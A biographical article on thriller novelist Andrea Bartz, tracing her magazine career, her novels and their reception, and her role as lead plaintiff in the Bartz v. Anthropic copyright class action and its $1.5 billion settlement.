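# Andrea Bartz: journalist, thriller novelist and lead plaintiff against Anthropic

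## From magazine journalism to a first novel, up to 2019

Andrea Bartz is an American journalist and thriller writer who published five novels between 2019 and 2025. The third, *We Were Never Here* (2021), was a New York Times bestseller. Outside the book trade she is known mainly for suing Anthropic, the company that makes the AI chatbot Claude. In August 2024 she and two nonfiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed a class action (a suit on behalf of many people with the same claim) accusing Anthropic of training its software on pirated books, including theirs. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle. One of the pirated books was Bartz's debut, *The Lost Night*, which was published almost four and a half years after she first had the idea for it.

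### Wisconsin, Northwestern and the magazines

Bartz grew up in Brookfield, Wisconsin, a suburb of Milwaukee, according to WPR's June 2025 profile *Meet the sisters from Wisconsin who rule the thriller novel genre* and what she told Milwaukee Magazine that year. The speaker biography in Fox Cities Book Festival's *Andrea Bartz* gives Milwaukee instead. As children, she and her sister Julia, now also a thriller writer, made books together. Bartz read Goosebumps, Lois Duncan and Christopher Pike, and thought this might have been because the suburbs were so calm.

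She chose journalism at college because it looked like a "respectable" way to live by writing, as she told Ferguson, in *A Day in the Life of a Published Author*, an early 2019 interview for the careers site Create & Cultivate. Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism gave her a bachelor's and a master's degree together in June 2008, after four years, with a minor in psychology. By then she had written for a Milwaukee weekly, the *Shepherd Express*, and interned at *Self* and *Money*. She moved to New York that summer. Her CV, which Bartz keeps on her website, lists these staff jobs:

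| Dates | Magazine | Post | Why she left |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008–May 2010 | *Self* | Editorial assistant | Moved to *Psychology Today* |
| June 2010–Oct. 2011 | *Psychology Today* | Senior news editor | Went freelance |
| Jan.–Dec. 2012 | *Whole Living* | Senior health editor | Magazine closed |
| Feb.–Aug. 2013 | *Glamour* | Senior editor | Took a deputy's job elsewhere |
| Aug. 2013–Feb. 2015 | *Fit Pregnancy* and *Natural Health* | Deputy editor | Both magazines closed |

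Bartz also blogged through most of these years, from *outs & ins* to *Pinch me!* (2017). Her posts show that she got the senior title at *Psychology Today* only in her last months there. They are also frank about how insecure magazine work was. *Whole Living* closed when its staff expected it to be sold. A little over two years later, a competitor bought *Fit Pregnancy* and *Natural Health*, shut the print editions and took over their subscription lists. Bartz insisted that both magazines were making money and that the competitor wanted them gone because they were successful. She was writing as a deputy editor who had been laid off, but she supported her view with audience figures.

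Her reporting leaned towards health and psychology. Her first feature for *Psychology Today*, in the July/August 2011 issue, was about "highly sensitive people", the psychologist Elaine Aron's term for those who react more strongly than most to stimulation and emotion. Aron reviewed the article in her Comfort Zone Newsletter (2011). She found it "reasonably accurate" and liked that Bartz had interviewed successful people with the trait, including a stand-up comedian and a chief executive. But she thought the article made highly sensitive people seem above all emotional, which she attributed partly to the need for strong words in popular magazines.

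Bartz investigated lipedema for *Marie Claire*. In this disorder, fat builds up under the skin, mostly on the hips and legs, and resists diet and exercise. *This Could Be the Reason You Can't Lose Weight* opens with a 24-year-old woman who had worked out five times a week for a year without losing a pound, and who waited five years for a diagnosis. Bartz then explains what doctors know about the condition, what they only suspect about the pain it causes, and why most American physicians have never heard of it. An endocrinologist tells her that medical schools teach students to check the heart and lungs but not fat. Liposuction is the only effective treatment in the article, and its main advocate there is a surgeon who performs it. Bartz notes that he is not impartial but adds that specialists elsewhere agree with him.

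She also wrote lighter, first-person service journalism. *How to Travel the World Without Begging for More Vacation Days* (Bartz, 2019) explains how to keep working while traveling by train, based on her two weeks in six European countries with a $669 rail pass. The article includes survey figures and her own mistakes, such as booking early departures when she functions poorly before lunchtime. She was still freelancing after her first novel came out, and her deadline on the trip was for a synopsis and 10,000 sample words of a third.

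### *Stuff Hipsters Hate*

In July 2009, a year into her job at *Self*, Bartz and her friend Brenna Ehrlich started *Stuff Hipsters Hate*, a humour blog on Tumblr. "Hipster" then meant, roughly, a young, arty, underemployed resident of north Brooklyn who hated anything popular, and the blog mocked hipsters by listing their dislikes. In Shelf Awareness' *Andrea Bartz* (2019), Bartz described the type as a bike messenger, dog walker, playwright and DJ in one, for whom hatred was "a way to signal smug superiority". She went to the same parties as the people she mocked. In 2011 the blog ran a contest for unsigned bands to write an anthem for Brooklyn, because she and Ehrlich were sick of songs about Manhattan.

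The blog drew more than 150,000 visitors a month, by Bartz's own count. Ulysses Press published the book version in September 2010, and *The New Yorker* called it "depressingly astute", a phrase Bartz later used when she was looking for an agent. The pair also wrote a weekly column on online manners for CNN's website from June 2010 to December 2012. One instalment, which CBS News' *Internet Etiquette* summarised, described four situations that call for more than a text or a wall post. In another, Bartz considered whether it is polite or annoying to answer a helpful email with just "Thanks!", but did not reach a conclusion.

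### Writing *The Lost Night*

The most exact chronology of the novel comes from a Substack post Bartz published in autumn 2025, after the Anthropic settlement. She wrote it to show how much work went into one pirated file, so she dwells on the hardship. Her blog posts from the time and her 2019 interviews mostly agree with it but differ on a few points.

On 22 September 2014, after abandoning several ideas for novels, Bartz typed a new one into what she calls a free-writing document, where she writes whatever comes to mind until she finds a plot. It involved a group of people in one place on one night, a death that looks like suicide or an accident, and everyone's version of events, as in the board game Clue. A few lines later, she chose the setting, McKibbin Lofts, a converted factory in Bushwick, Brooklyn, that was full of young tenants and open parties. She never lived there, but she had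 spent a good part of 2009 in that world, and some old emails and texts had just reminded her of it.

She began that night, with no idea how to write a whodunnit. She also feared that readers would dismiss a book about hipsters. She credits a novelist friend, Leah Konen, with getting her past that fear by telling her to "go all in" on a bad first draft. In November she joined National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to write 50,000 words in thirty days, and reached 51,000. By January 2015 she had 70,000. The magazines closed in February. She set March aside for the novel, turned down some freelance work and planned a writing residency in the south of France.

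On 11 May 2015 Bartz sent the manuscript to its first reader, a friend who also wrote fiction. The friend's notes were "long and tough and correct", and rewriting took almost another year and a half. Meanwhile she worked on the launch team of a free Hearst magazine, then in Hearst's sponsored-content studio, then at the wellness site MindBodyGreen. In 2025 she told Milwaukee Magazine that the manuscript had been "a fun side project" from her time in magazines, which fits the first five months, but for the next two years she worked on it between freelance jobs.

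### How the book found a publisher

Large American publishers rarely read fiction sent directly by unknown authors. Their editors buy books through literary agents, who take a commission, usually 15 per cent of the author's earnings from the book. To get an agent, a writer sends a query, a one-page letter pitching the book, often with some opening pages attached. Unsolicited queries go into what the trade calls the slush pile, and most do not get the writer an agent.

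Bartz judged her manuscript ready on 31 October 2016. She researched agents the way a reporter would, as she explained in *How I Found my Literary Agent* (Women Writers, Women's Books). She paid for a database of publishing deals, looked up who represented novels like hers, and kept a spreadsheet of agents in two tiers. One of them, Alexandra Machinist of the agency ICM, had tweeted that she wanted psychological suspense in the manner of Tana French and Gillian Flynn. Bartz spent weeks on her query letter, cutting the plot summary from two long paragraphs to one short one. The final version pitched the book as *The Girl on the Train* meets the HBO series *Girls*.

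Bartz sent 27 queries within a few days. About a week later an agent made an offer, and she told all the others, as custom allows. About a dozen asked for the full manuscript and three offered to represent her, and she chose Machinist. That is a very good result for unsolicited queries, though the first offer presumably prompted some of the others to respond sooner.

After one more revision, Bartz's agent sent the book to editors at publishing houses, in January 2017 according to her 2025 post or in February according to her 2019 interviews. The editors turned it down one after another. Bartz told Shelf Awareness that the market was crowded with psychological suspense with unreliable female narrators, and that many editors doubted this one would stand out.

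The novel still had a chance because of a "revise and resubmit", in which an editor declines a book as it stands but agrees to read a new version. Bartz rebuilt the novel without a contract, payment or any promise of a sale. In 2025 she recalled one such editor, and a phone call in which she heard the novel's faults but no suggestions for fixing them. In 2019 she had told both Shelf Awareness and Ferguson that there were two such editors, and that their notes made the book much stronger. The 2019 account is more likely to be right, because she gave it twice within two years of the events.

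Bartz sent the new draft to her agent on 5 July 2017. On 25 July Machinist emailed that they had an offer from Hilary Teeman at Crown, the Penguin Random House imprint that published Flynn's *Gone Girl*. (The Create & Cultivate interview dates the offer to summer 2016, but Bartz didn't have an agent then, so this must be a mistake.) Bartz revised the book again under Teeman's direction, then worked through line edits for style, copyedits for grammar and consistency, and proofs of the typeset pages. Crown published it on 26 February 2019.

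Asked how journalism had helped her fiction, Bartz named speed, ease with deadlines and a thick skin about edits. She told Shelf Awareness that after a decade at women's magazines she did not see "a single word of mine as precious". Her working history supports this, since she met a monthly word target while holding a full-time job and took a novel apart because of a discouraging phone call. Magazines did not teach her to construct a plot, and that took up most of the three years before the sale. Her accounts do not mention any editor or agent she knew from magazines helping her, although her bylines gave her a useful paragraph in the query letter.

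### The novel and its reception

*The Lost Night* is narrated by Lindsay Bach, head fact-checker at a glossy magazine. In 2009, when she was 23, her friends lived in Calhoun Lofts, Bartz's fictional version of McKibbin. Their ringleader, the beautiful and changeable Edie, had recently begun to edge Lindsay out. One Friday in August, while a band played two floors above, Edie died of a gunshot wound in her apartment, with a suicide note open on her laptop, and the group scattered afterward.

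Ten years later, Lindsay has dinner with Sarah, who found Edie's body. Sarah mentions details that once made her suspect foul play, such as the gun being in Edie's right hand although Edie was left-handed. She also says Lindsay was not at the concert, though Lindsay has always believed she was. Lindsay had blacked out from drinking that night. A video from the time makes her wonder whether somebody killed Edie and whether she was involved. She investigates as a fact-checker would, using case files, old devices and other people's recollections, but she trusts her own memory least of all her sources. Bartz wrote the first draft without knowing the solution.

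Lindsey Anderson reviewed the book in Milwaukee Magazine's *New Books from Wisconsin Authors Coming This Spring*. She thought the premise promising and the language "more lyrical than you'd typically find in a thriller", and she found hidden depths in characters who partly conform to the hipster stereotype. The review was short and ran in a column on local authors, so it came with some goodwill. The novel also received starred reviews from *Library Journal* and *Booklist*, according to Marie Claire's author page, *Andrea Bartz*. These count for more because librarians and booksellers use the trade press to decide what to order. Her biographies also cite best-of-2019 lists in *Glamour*, *Marie Claire* and *Real Simple*. Those lists carry less weight, because Bartz had worked for *Glamour* and written for *Marie Claire*, and she was already quoting all three around the day of publication, too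 early for anyone to have judged the year's books.

Before publication she had also sold Cartel Entertainment an option on *The Lost Night* for a limited series, with the actor Mila Kunis as a producer. An option is a paid, time-limited right to develop a book for film or television. The producer pays a small part of the full price at the start, then looks for a writer, a network and money while nobody else can buy the rights. The rest is due only if the production goes ahead. Often it does not, and the rights go back to the author. In November 2019 Bartz wrote that Kunis was turning the book into a series, but her *Marie Claire* biography from after 2023 describes the book only as "optioned". In 2012 a production company had also optioned her screenplay *Classic Love Story*, a Brooklyn romance with some magical realism, and no film of it appears among her later credits.

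## The thrillers that made her a bestselling author, 2020 to 2025

Bartz sold her second novel in September 2018, five months before *The Lost Night* came out. It was the first of four thrillers she published with Ballantine, another Penguin Random House imprint. *We Were Never Here* sold far better than the other three, probably more because of a celebrity's book club than because of the reviews.

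### *The Herd*

*The Herd* (March 2020) takes place in a women-only coworking club in Manhattan with a beauty bar and a waiting list. Its founder, Eleanor Walsh, made her name with an ethical cosmetics brand. Somebody has been painting misogynist graffiti on the club's walls, and Eleanor disappears on the night she is due to make a big announcement. Two sisters, Hana and Katie, take turns narrating. Hana is the club's publicist and has known Eleanor since Harvard. Katie is a journalist whose last book project fell apart, and she is secretly planning to write about Eleanor instead.

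Hilary Teeman, the editor who had bought *The Lost Night*, rejected Bartz's first two ideas for a follow-up. Bartz was displeased at the time but later grateful, she told Dawn Ius in *Dying to Be Part of the Club* (2020). She told the novelist Angie Kim, a friend, in an interview for The Rumpus that Teeman made her work out what had appealed to readers of her debut. Bartz concluded that they liked flawed heroines who run into sexism, and complicated friendships between women rather than the romances at the centre of most suspense about women. Teeman bought the third idea on the basis of a pitch and two sample chapters, with the manuscript due four months later. Bartz stopped freelancing, wrote a draft in three months and spent the fourth making it consistent. Teeman then had her cut a main character, Eleanor's cofounder, and replot the ending.

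Bartz based the setting on her visits to The Wing, a New York club of this kind. The Wing was supposed to give women a break from male attention, but she noticed herself dressing up and turning on the charm to impress the other women. The novel is about the contradictory standards for ambitious women, who must be "competent but not bossy", as she told Kim. In interviews she tended to side with the founders. When a former employee complained that The Wing was like any other company out to make money, Bartz asked whether anyone would criticise a male chief executive for that. She made a similar case in a Marie Claire article, headlined with the claim that women are allowed to be mean bosses too. But The Wing sold its memberships partly on feminism, so its staff had some reason to expect more of it than of an ordinary company.

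Reviewers thought *The Herd* was tougher on such founders than Bartz was in her interviews. An unsigned review in Publishers Weekly praised her as "especially astute" about the hypocrisy of glamorous careerist feminism. Norah Piehl wrote in Bookreporter that the novel stripped the "airbrushed façade" from feminist capitalism. Some readers told Bartz the book could not be feminist when its women were so mean to each other. She replied that her target was a culture that teaches women to "pull the ladder up behind them".

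Reviewers agreed less about the plot. Kirkus Reviews (2019) called the book "soapy and fun" but said its speed hurt the characters a little. Piehl found it "a tad draggy" in places because of all the detail about means and motive, and Publishers Weekly said too many last-minute twists muddled the ending. *Real Simple*, *Good Housekeeping*, CrimeReads and *Marie Claire* put the book on their best-of-2020 lists.

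Ballantine published *The Herd* on 24 March 2020, when New York City was the centre of the American coronavirus outbreak. When Jocelyn McClurg interviewed Bartz by phone for Kirkus Reviews the day before, Bartz was sheltering in her studio apartment and learning to use Zoom, because the pandemic had ended her bookstore tour and many of the shops had shut.

### *We Were Never Here*

Bartz had already finished a first draft of her third novel, then called *The Visitors*, when the lockdown began. She revised its scenes of foreign travel in a 400-square-foot apartment that she could hardly leave.

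Emily and Kristen have been best friends since they were students at Northwestern, Bartz's university. Emily lives in Milwaukee, Kristen has moved to Australia, and they meet once a year for a trip somewhere remote. In Cambodia, Kristen killed a man who was sexually assaulting Emily. A year later, on their last night in Chile, Emily comes back to their room and finds Kristen standing over the body of a backpacker. Kristen says he attacked her. They cover up the death and go home. Emily, badly shaken, tries to distance herself from Kristen and focus on her new boyfriend and therapy. Then Kristen turns up on her doorstep, moves back to Milwaukee, and starts appearing at Emily's yoga studio and her therapist's office.

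Bartz told Ius that, unlike her first two books, this one is not a mystery. The reader knows early on that two men are dead and that the friends hid it. The suspense comes from the police inquiry and, above all, from Kristen. Bartz told Kim she was writing about the "casual violence" that women suffer while not being allowed to do physical harm themselves. Emily saw what happened in Cambodia but has only Kristen's word for what happened in Chile. Doubting Kristen is awkward for her because Kristen says a man assaulted her, and she once rescued Emily from an assault.

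Trade reviewers liked the friendship in *We Were Never Here* (2021) but had reservations about the ending. *Publishers Weekly* said Bartz dramatised the "increasingly creepy relationship" well but called the conclusion slightly confusing. *Library Journal* also found the ending confusing, but called the novel "gripping and thoughtful" and particularly praised its treatment of feminism and the psychology of memory. *Kirkus Reviews* called the plot exhilarating but found the last ten pages or so weaker than the rest. On her website, Bartz quotes all three reviews without the reservations, as authors usually do. She also quotes a starred *Booklist* review, with comparisons to Hitchcock and Patricia Highsmith, and the *Los Angeles Times*, which admired her "expert vivisection of female modes of communication and competition".

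### Reese's Book Club and the Netflix film

Reese's Book Club is part of Hello Sunshine, the media company that the actor Reese Witherspoon founded. The club picks one book a month, always with a woman at the centre of the story. Witherspoon announces the choice to her millions of Instagram followers, and the club promotes it online for the rest of the month. The publisher prints the club's round seal on the cover, and many shops display its picks separately. Publishers normally learn of the choice in confidence, early enough to print extra copies.

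*We Were Never Here* was the August 2021 pick of Reese Witherspoon's book club. Kirkus Reviews had listed it for 13 July, but Ballantine published it on 3 August, possibly because of the club. Witherspoon said the book had kept her up "way too late turning pages". It peaked at number three on the New York Times fiction list, number five on the *Publishers Weekly* list and number ten on the *USA Today* list. Bartz's biographies call it an "instant" bestseller, which in the book trade means it made the list in its first week on sale.

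Witherspoon's endorsement seems to explain much of the success of *We Were Never Here*. Other things may have helped. *Marie Claire* chose the novel for its own club the same month, Book of the Month offered it as an extra, and a thriller about holidays abroad may also have appealed to people who had spent a year at home. But *The Herd* had received a similar mixture of praise and complaint without comparable success, as would her fourth novel, which *Marie Claire* also picked, and neither had Witherspoon's endorsement. Bartz sees it in roughly the same way. She divides her career into deals before and after "Reese" and compares the book's success to a winning lottery ticket.

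Netflix optioned the novel. According to The Daily Northwestern's *From the white page to the silver screen* (2021), the plan by November 2021 was a film produced by the actor Molly Sims and the television producer Greg Berlanti, and Bartz described it as still at a very early stage. No film has followed, and the option has very probably lapsed. Bartz wrote in August 2025 that her most promising film options "aren't renewed". She did not name Netflix, but its option seems the most promising she had. The notes for her episode of the podcast Carter Wilson's Making It Up also refer to the option in the past tense. The introduction to She Writes' *NYT Bestselling Author Andrea Bartz Talks All About Substack*, an interview from after May 2025, still describes the book as "in development at Netflix", but magazines and websites often reuse old biographies.

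### *The Spare Room*

*The Spare Room* (June 2023) is a lockdown thriller, although Bartz had told McClurg in March 2020 not to expect a pandemic thriller from her. She said then that other writers she knew were full of ideas for them, and that "whenever I see other people moving into a genre, I run away from it".

Kelly, an out-of-work marketer, has moved to Philadelphia for her fiancé's job and is stuck there with him when the engagement collapses. Sabrina, a school friend who now writes bestselling erotic novels, invites her to stay. Sabrina and her husband Nathan, who has a senior post at the Department of Defense, live in a gated mansion in Virginia next to a cemetery. Kelly finds she is attracted to both, and they open their marriage to her. Then she learns that their previous partner has gone missing.

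The underlying theme is power in a relationship of three people, two of whom are married. In Bookreporter's *The Spare Room*, Rebecca Munro points out that the couple have a surname, a house deed and a private language in common, while Kelly shares their kitchen and their bed but not their secrets. Munro thought Bartz was brave to build a thriller on polyamory. The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews' *The Spare Room* summed up the novel as "plenty of sex but little sense" and had trouble believing in a heroine who dismisses one dire warning after another. The Publishers Weekly review of *The Spare Room* (2023) was more positive about the plotting and called two twists "truly game-changing", but described the ending as far-fetched and likely to disappoint readers.

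The television show *Good Morning America* made the book a "Bonus Buzz Pick", and magazines including *People*, *Elle* and *Harper's Bazaar* recommended it for the summer, but it sold below expectations.

### *The Last Ferry Out*

*The Last Ferry Out* (20 May 2025) is set abroad again, on Isla Colel, a fictional Mexican island with 250 inhabitants, whose tourist trade hurricanes have ruined. Abby's fiancée Eszter died there four months earlier of an allergic reaction, about twenty feet from the EpiPen that could have saved her. Abby arrives with little more than a photograph of Eszter among the island's expatriates. She soon learns that Eszter, who claimed to have found the island by chance, had been there before and had paid a year's rent in cash. One of the expatriates tells Abby she deserves to know the truth, then vanishes. When Abby decides to leave, storms have stopped the ferry.

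In *The Last Ferry Out* (2025), Eszter's parents never accepted her engagement to a woman and will not speak to Abby, so Abby has nobody to mourn with. Munro, again reviewing for Bookreporter, praised how Bartz handled this and the damage that tourism does, and called her "an author at the top of her game". Publishers Weekly found the novel "sadder and stranger" than the locked-room mystery it first resembles, and warned off squeamish readers.

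Off-Center Views' *The Last Ferry Out Will Likely Satisfy NA Readers* (2025) gave the novel three stars. The blogger thought it worked as a thriller and liked how it exposed the characters' colonial habits of mind, but complained of too much foreshadowing and a forced resolution. NPR's *Fresh Air*, quoted on Andrea Bartz's *The Last Ferry Out* page, liked that "every loose thread gets tied in the end". Both reviews may be describing the same tidy ending. The page also carries recommendations from other novelists, but two of these carry less weight because they come from Bartz's sister Julia and her friend Leah Konen.

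Bartz told She Writes that this was her worst-selling book. It had no foreign sales either, and no interest from Hollywood.

### Sales, advances and options

The author biography on Penguin Random House's *The Lost Night* page puts the total for Bartz's books at more than half a million copies worldwide. Publishers use round numbers like this as advertising, but this one is consistent with what Bartz has written in much less flattering contexts. Her August 2025 essay, *Being a Bestseller Doesn't Actually Guarantee Anything*, mentions a book that sold "hundreds of thousands of copies", clearly *We Were Never Here*. That book must account for a large part of the total, possibly most of it. She had given a breakdown by title two weeks earlier in her Substack newsletter, *Get It Write*.

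Her advances rose and fell with these sales. An advance is what a publisher pays before publication, and the author earns nothing more until the book's royalties have covered it. After the Witherspoon pick, Bartz's agent negotiated a deal about three times as large as her earlier ones. The books that followed sold less than Ballantine had hoped, and her advances went back to their old range. Bartz gave these details to the website How I Make Money Writing, according to Famous Writing Routines' *Inside a Six-Figure Author Income*. She also said that about three quarters of her six-figure income came from books and screen options, and the rest from freelance journalism, consulting, speaking and retreats. But in the August essay she wondered, "not actually all that absurdly", whether her publisher would keep working with her.

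By 2025, no adaptation of her books had started production, including Mila Kunis's series of *The Lost Night* and the Netflix film, so she had never received a full purchase price. Options and "shopping agreements", which let a producer pitch a book to studios for a time, have paid her between $2,500 and $50,000 each. Her publisher also lists Hulu among the companies that optioned her thrillers, without naming the book.

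### What the novels share

Bartz told McClurg that she likes "close-knit, closed-door" worlds, with herself as the guide who lets the reader in. The examples she had then were the loft building in *The Lost Night* and the club in *The Herd*, but the mansion and the island also fit. In each place, a woman discovers that she did not really know someone close to her, usually a female friend. In *The Last Ferry Out* that person is a fiancée, and in *The Spare Room* the friend becomes a lover, so Bartz moved somewhat away from the formula she had worked out with Teeman.

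Ambition is the main subject only in *The Herd*, though several of her characters have jobs close to her own: a fact-checker, a journalist, a bestselling novelist. Unreliable memory matters most in *The Lost Night*, whose narrator had blacked out, and in *We Were Never Here*. The travel in her novels came from her journalism. She had written guides for *Marie Claire* to a Costa Rican beach town and to Mexico's lesser-known spring-break resorts, and she told Kim that she relied on trips for ideas.

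### How she works

Bartz starts with a premise and no outline, a method writers call "pantsing" (flying by the seat of one's pants). She says in Ravishly's *The Herd*, a 2020 interview, that the worst advice she ever received was that a novelist must plan the plot first. She says she would never begin if she waited until she knew the ending. She compares writing this way to driving a winding road at night, when the headlights show only the next bend.

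The free-writing document in which she found *The Lost Night* was an early version of this. By the time of *The Herd* she had a more definite routine. In the first half of a draft she scatters small mysteries and odd details, which she calls "loaded mouse traps", without knowing what they are for. When she began chapter one of *The Herd*, she did not know who had painted the graffiti or what had gone wrong with Katie's last book. Everyone is a suspect to her too, so the false leads come naturally. The writing stops being fun around the midpoint, when she has to start "landing all the planes".

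Bartz writes for twenty minutes, rests for five and repeats, with her phone in another room. She uses a website that recalculates her daily target if she falls behind. Her normal pace in 2020 was 600 words a day. Three months at that rate would produce about 54,000 words, too few for a book of more than 300 pages, so she must have written *The Herd* much faster. She told Kim she never wanted to do "a mad sprint like that again".

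The method leaves a great deal to revision and to early readers such as Teeman. It may also explain why critics complained that the endings of all four Ballantine novels were muddled, confusing, far-fetched or forced. Thrillers often attract such complaints, including many by writers who outline. But Bartz also describes having difficulty in the second half, when she has to find reasons for things she put in without one. She has not changed her mind about outlines, and in January 2026 she discussed life as an "intuitive pantser" in the Writers on Writing podcast episode *Andrea Bartz, author of The Last Ferry Out* (2026).

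## How she came to sue Anthropic, and what the case decided

Two or three months after *The Spare Room* came out in June 2023, Bartz typed her name into a search tool on *The Atlantic*'s website. The tool searched a collection of pirated books that companies had used to train generative AI, and it turned up *The Lost Night*. In a Substack post about the years she spent on that novel, Bartz wrote that she felt "robbed, betrayed, and profoundly violated".

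She dates the search to 19 August 2023, which is probably about five weeks too early. *Class Action Complaint* (Bartz, Graeber and Johnson, 2024), which opened the lawsuit, cites two *Atlantic* articles on pirated books and AI, dated 19 August and 25 September. The search tool seems to have come with the second. She also remembers being hard at work on her fourth book, but that book, *The Spare Room*, was already on sale. None of this affected the case.

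A developer named Shawn Presser announced the collection, called Books3, in October 2020. He described it as a copy of everything on Bibliotik, a pirate library (a website that offers unauthorised copies of books), and counted 196,640 titles. Books3 then became part of the Pile, a large free dataset for training AI that the nonprofit EleutherAI put online. In July 2024, a spokesperson for Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the Pile for Claude, and Bartz sued the next month. The settlement, however, is based on Anthropic's own downloads from two other pirate libraries, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), so an author whose book was only in Books3 got nothing.

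### One of three named plaintiffs

Once a judge certifies a class action, the named plaintiffs who brought it represent every member of the class, and a settlement binds all members who do not opt out in time. Class actions suit copyright cases like this one because a court will often award only $750 for a book, far less than it costs to sue.

Bartz has described the search several times, but in her Substack account she goes from it to becoming a plaintiff "a year later" without saying whether she approached the lawyers or they approached her. Of the other two plaintiffs, Graeber wrote the true-crime book *The Good Nurse* and Johnson wrote *The Feather Thief*. The case is called *Bartz v. Anthropic* because her name came first in the complaint, which lists the three plaintiffs alphabetically. The formal class representative is Andrea Bartz, Inc., the company through which she owns her copyrights.

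Bartz and colleagues filed the complaint in San Francisco on 19 August 2024. They listed all four novels she had published by then, but accused Anthropic of infringing only *The Lost Night*, the one publicly reported to be in Books3. They could not see Anthropic's training data, so they had to infer what was in it.

Their argument started from how a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI behind Claude, is made. Developers run text through the model with words missing, compare its predictions with the real words, and adjust it to reduce the error, millions of times or more. This requires copying the text. The authors said Anthropic should have paid for those copies, and that it had cost them book sales and licence fees. They also said Claude was flooding the market with cheap competition. They cited Tim Boucher, who produced 97 short books in under a year with Claude and ChatGPT,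 spending six to eight hours on each. This was weak evidence of harm to novelists, since the headline of an article they cited put his earnings at roughly $2,000.

Bartz says the three plaintiffs spent "hundreds of hours" on the case. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that they reviewed filings, answered extensive requests for documents and information, gave sworn testimony to Anthropic's lawyers and travelled to San Francisco for several hearings. She added that they took a large part in negotiating the settlement, signed declarations supporting it, edited the claim form and explained the deal to other authors. The judge wrote that they had treated these duties "as their jobs".

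The lawyers asked for $50,000 for each named plaintiff. Martínez-Olguín called that unreasonable and awarded $15,000 each. She noted that judges have awarded more to named plaintiffs who risked retaliation, such as employees suing Silicon Valley companies, but that nobody had shown such a risk here. If "hundreds" of hours means at least two hundred each, Bartz earned at most $75 an hour. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts the lawyers' fee at about $2,953 an hour, though they would have earned nothing if they had lost.

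### The ruling on fair use

Anthropic's main defence was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier used the work for a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative" use, and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training an LLM on books was fair use because the purpose was "to turn a hard corner and create something different" rather than to replace them (TechCrunch, excerpted in Currier, 2025). But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them, and that part of the case would go to trial.

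The authors lost on the issue that mattered most to Bartz but kept a claim about piracy. That claim became very valuable when Alsup certified the class on 17 July, as Law360 reported. He limited the class to books from LibGen and PiLiMi. A copyright owner can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss, usually at least $750 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. For the 482,460 books eventually on the list, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification, but the two sides agreed terms in August, before the court had ruled.

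### What Anthropic agreed to

The lawyers presented the settlement to the court on 5 September 2025. Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September, after the two sides worked to address his concerns. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement on record, and destroy the files it had taken from the two libraries. In return, class members gave up their claims over the company's past copying of the listed books, whether for training or storage. They can still sue over anything Claude produces and anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

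Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi collections was in the training data of any LLM it had released commercially. The statement does not cover research models or Books3. But Anthropic paid for taking the books from pirates, and its statement makes the usual short description of the case, that it paid authors for training Claude on their books, misleading.

The pirate collections held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement*, a guide from a blog that warns authors about bad deals. Fewer than 500,000 qualified for the settlement. A book needed a standard identifying number and had to have been registered for US copyright within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Many authors leave registration to their publishers, and some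 discovered only then that nobody had registered their books.

Alsup has since retired, so Martínez-Olguín, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She overruled every objection, including those from authors who thought the sum too low. She pointed out that the class would have got nothing if it had lost at trial, and that higher courts might have cut an award of billions. Owners of 1,802 works had opted out in time, which left them free to sue on their own. The judge allowed only two late opt-outs, one for the novelist Laura Esquivel, who had had a stroke, and one for her nephew, who is also her co-author.

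### About $3,100 a book

Dividing $1.5 billion by the 482,460 listed books gives $3,109 each. The actual payment depends on how much comes off for costs and how many owners file a claim. By April 2026, they had claimed 440,490 books, or 91.3 per cent, an extraordinary rate for a class action. The novelist Courtney Milan worked out the sum below, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduced:

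| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Less lawyers' fees | $101,561,111 |
| Less lawyers' expenses | $2,635,197 |
| Less reserve for running the settlement | $18,220,000 |
| Less awards to the three named plaintiffs | $45,000 |
| Left for copyright owners | $1,377,538,692 |
| For each of 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |

The two results are so close because costs took about 8 per cent of the money and about 9 per cent of the books went unclaimed.

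If the publisher still holds the rights, it and the author split the money equally by default, so the author receives about $1,560. Self-published authors, and those whose rights have reverted to them, keep all of it. Many writers resented the split. Bloomsbury announced that 14,087 of its titles were in the settlement, and Writer Beware calculated that the company would receive about $21 million for them.

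Bartz's share must be small. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* dates Anthropic's downloading to 10 August 2022, before her last two novels came out, so probably no more than three of her books qualify. Half the full amount for each of three books would give her about $4,700, on top of the $15,000.

Several appeals were filed in August 2026. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the lawyers' fees, including one that had signed the original complaint, and another came from a class member who objected to the settlement itself. The appeals did not stop the first payments, which the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website had announced for the week of 23 November, at about 70 per cent of the total. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on 28 November that the payments had begun to arrive, at $2,203.56 a book before any split, and that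 Milan had confirmed receiving hers. The rest depends on Anthropic's final deposit of $450 million plus interest, which is due around 19 December because the company's stock market listing on 19 November gave it thirty days to pay.

### Her verdict, and the replies to it

On 29 September 2025, four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval, Bartz called it a victory in a *New York Times* essay, which Currier excerpted at length. She wrote that a thriller writer had taken on a company then worth $183 billion, and that the industry now knew it was "not above the law", a phrase she had already used in her declaration to the court. She acknowledged that a settlement sets no legal precedent but hoped this one would be "the first domino to fall".

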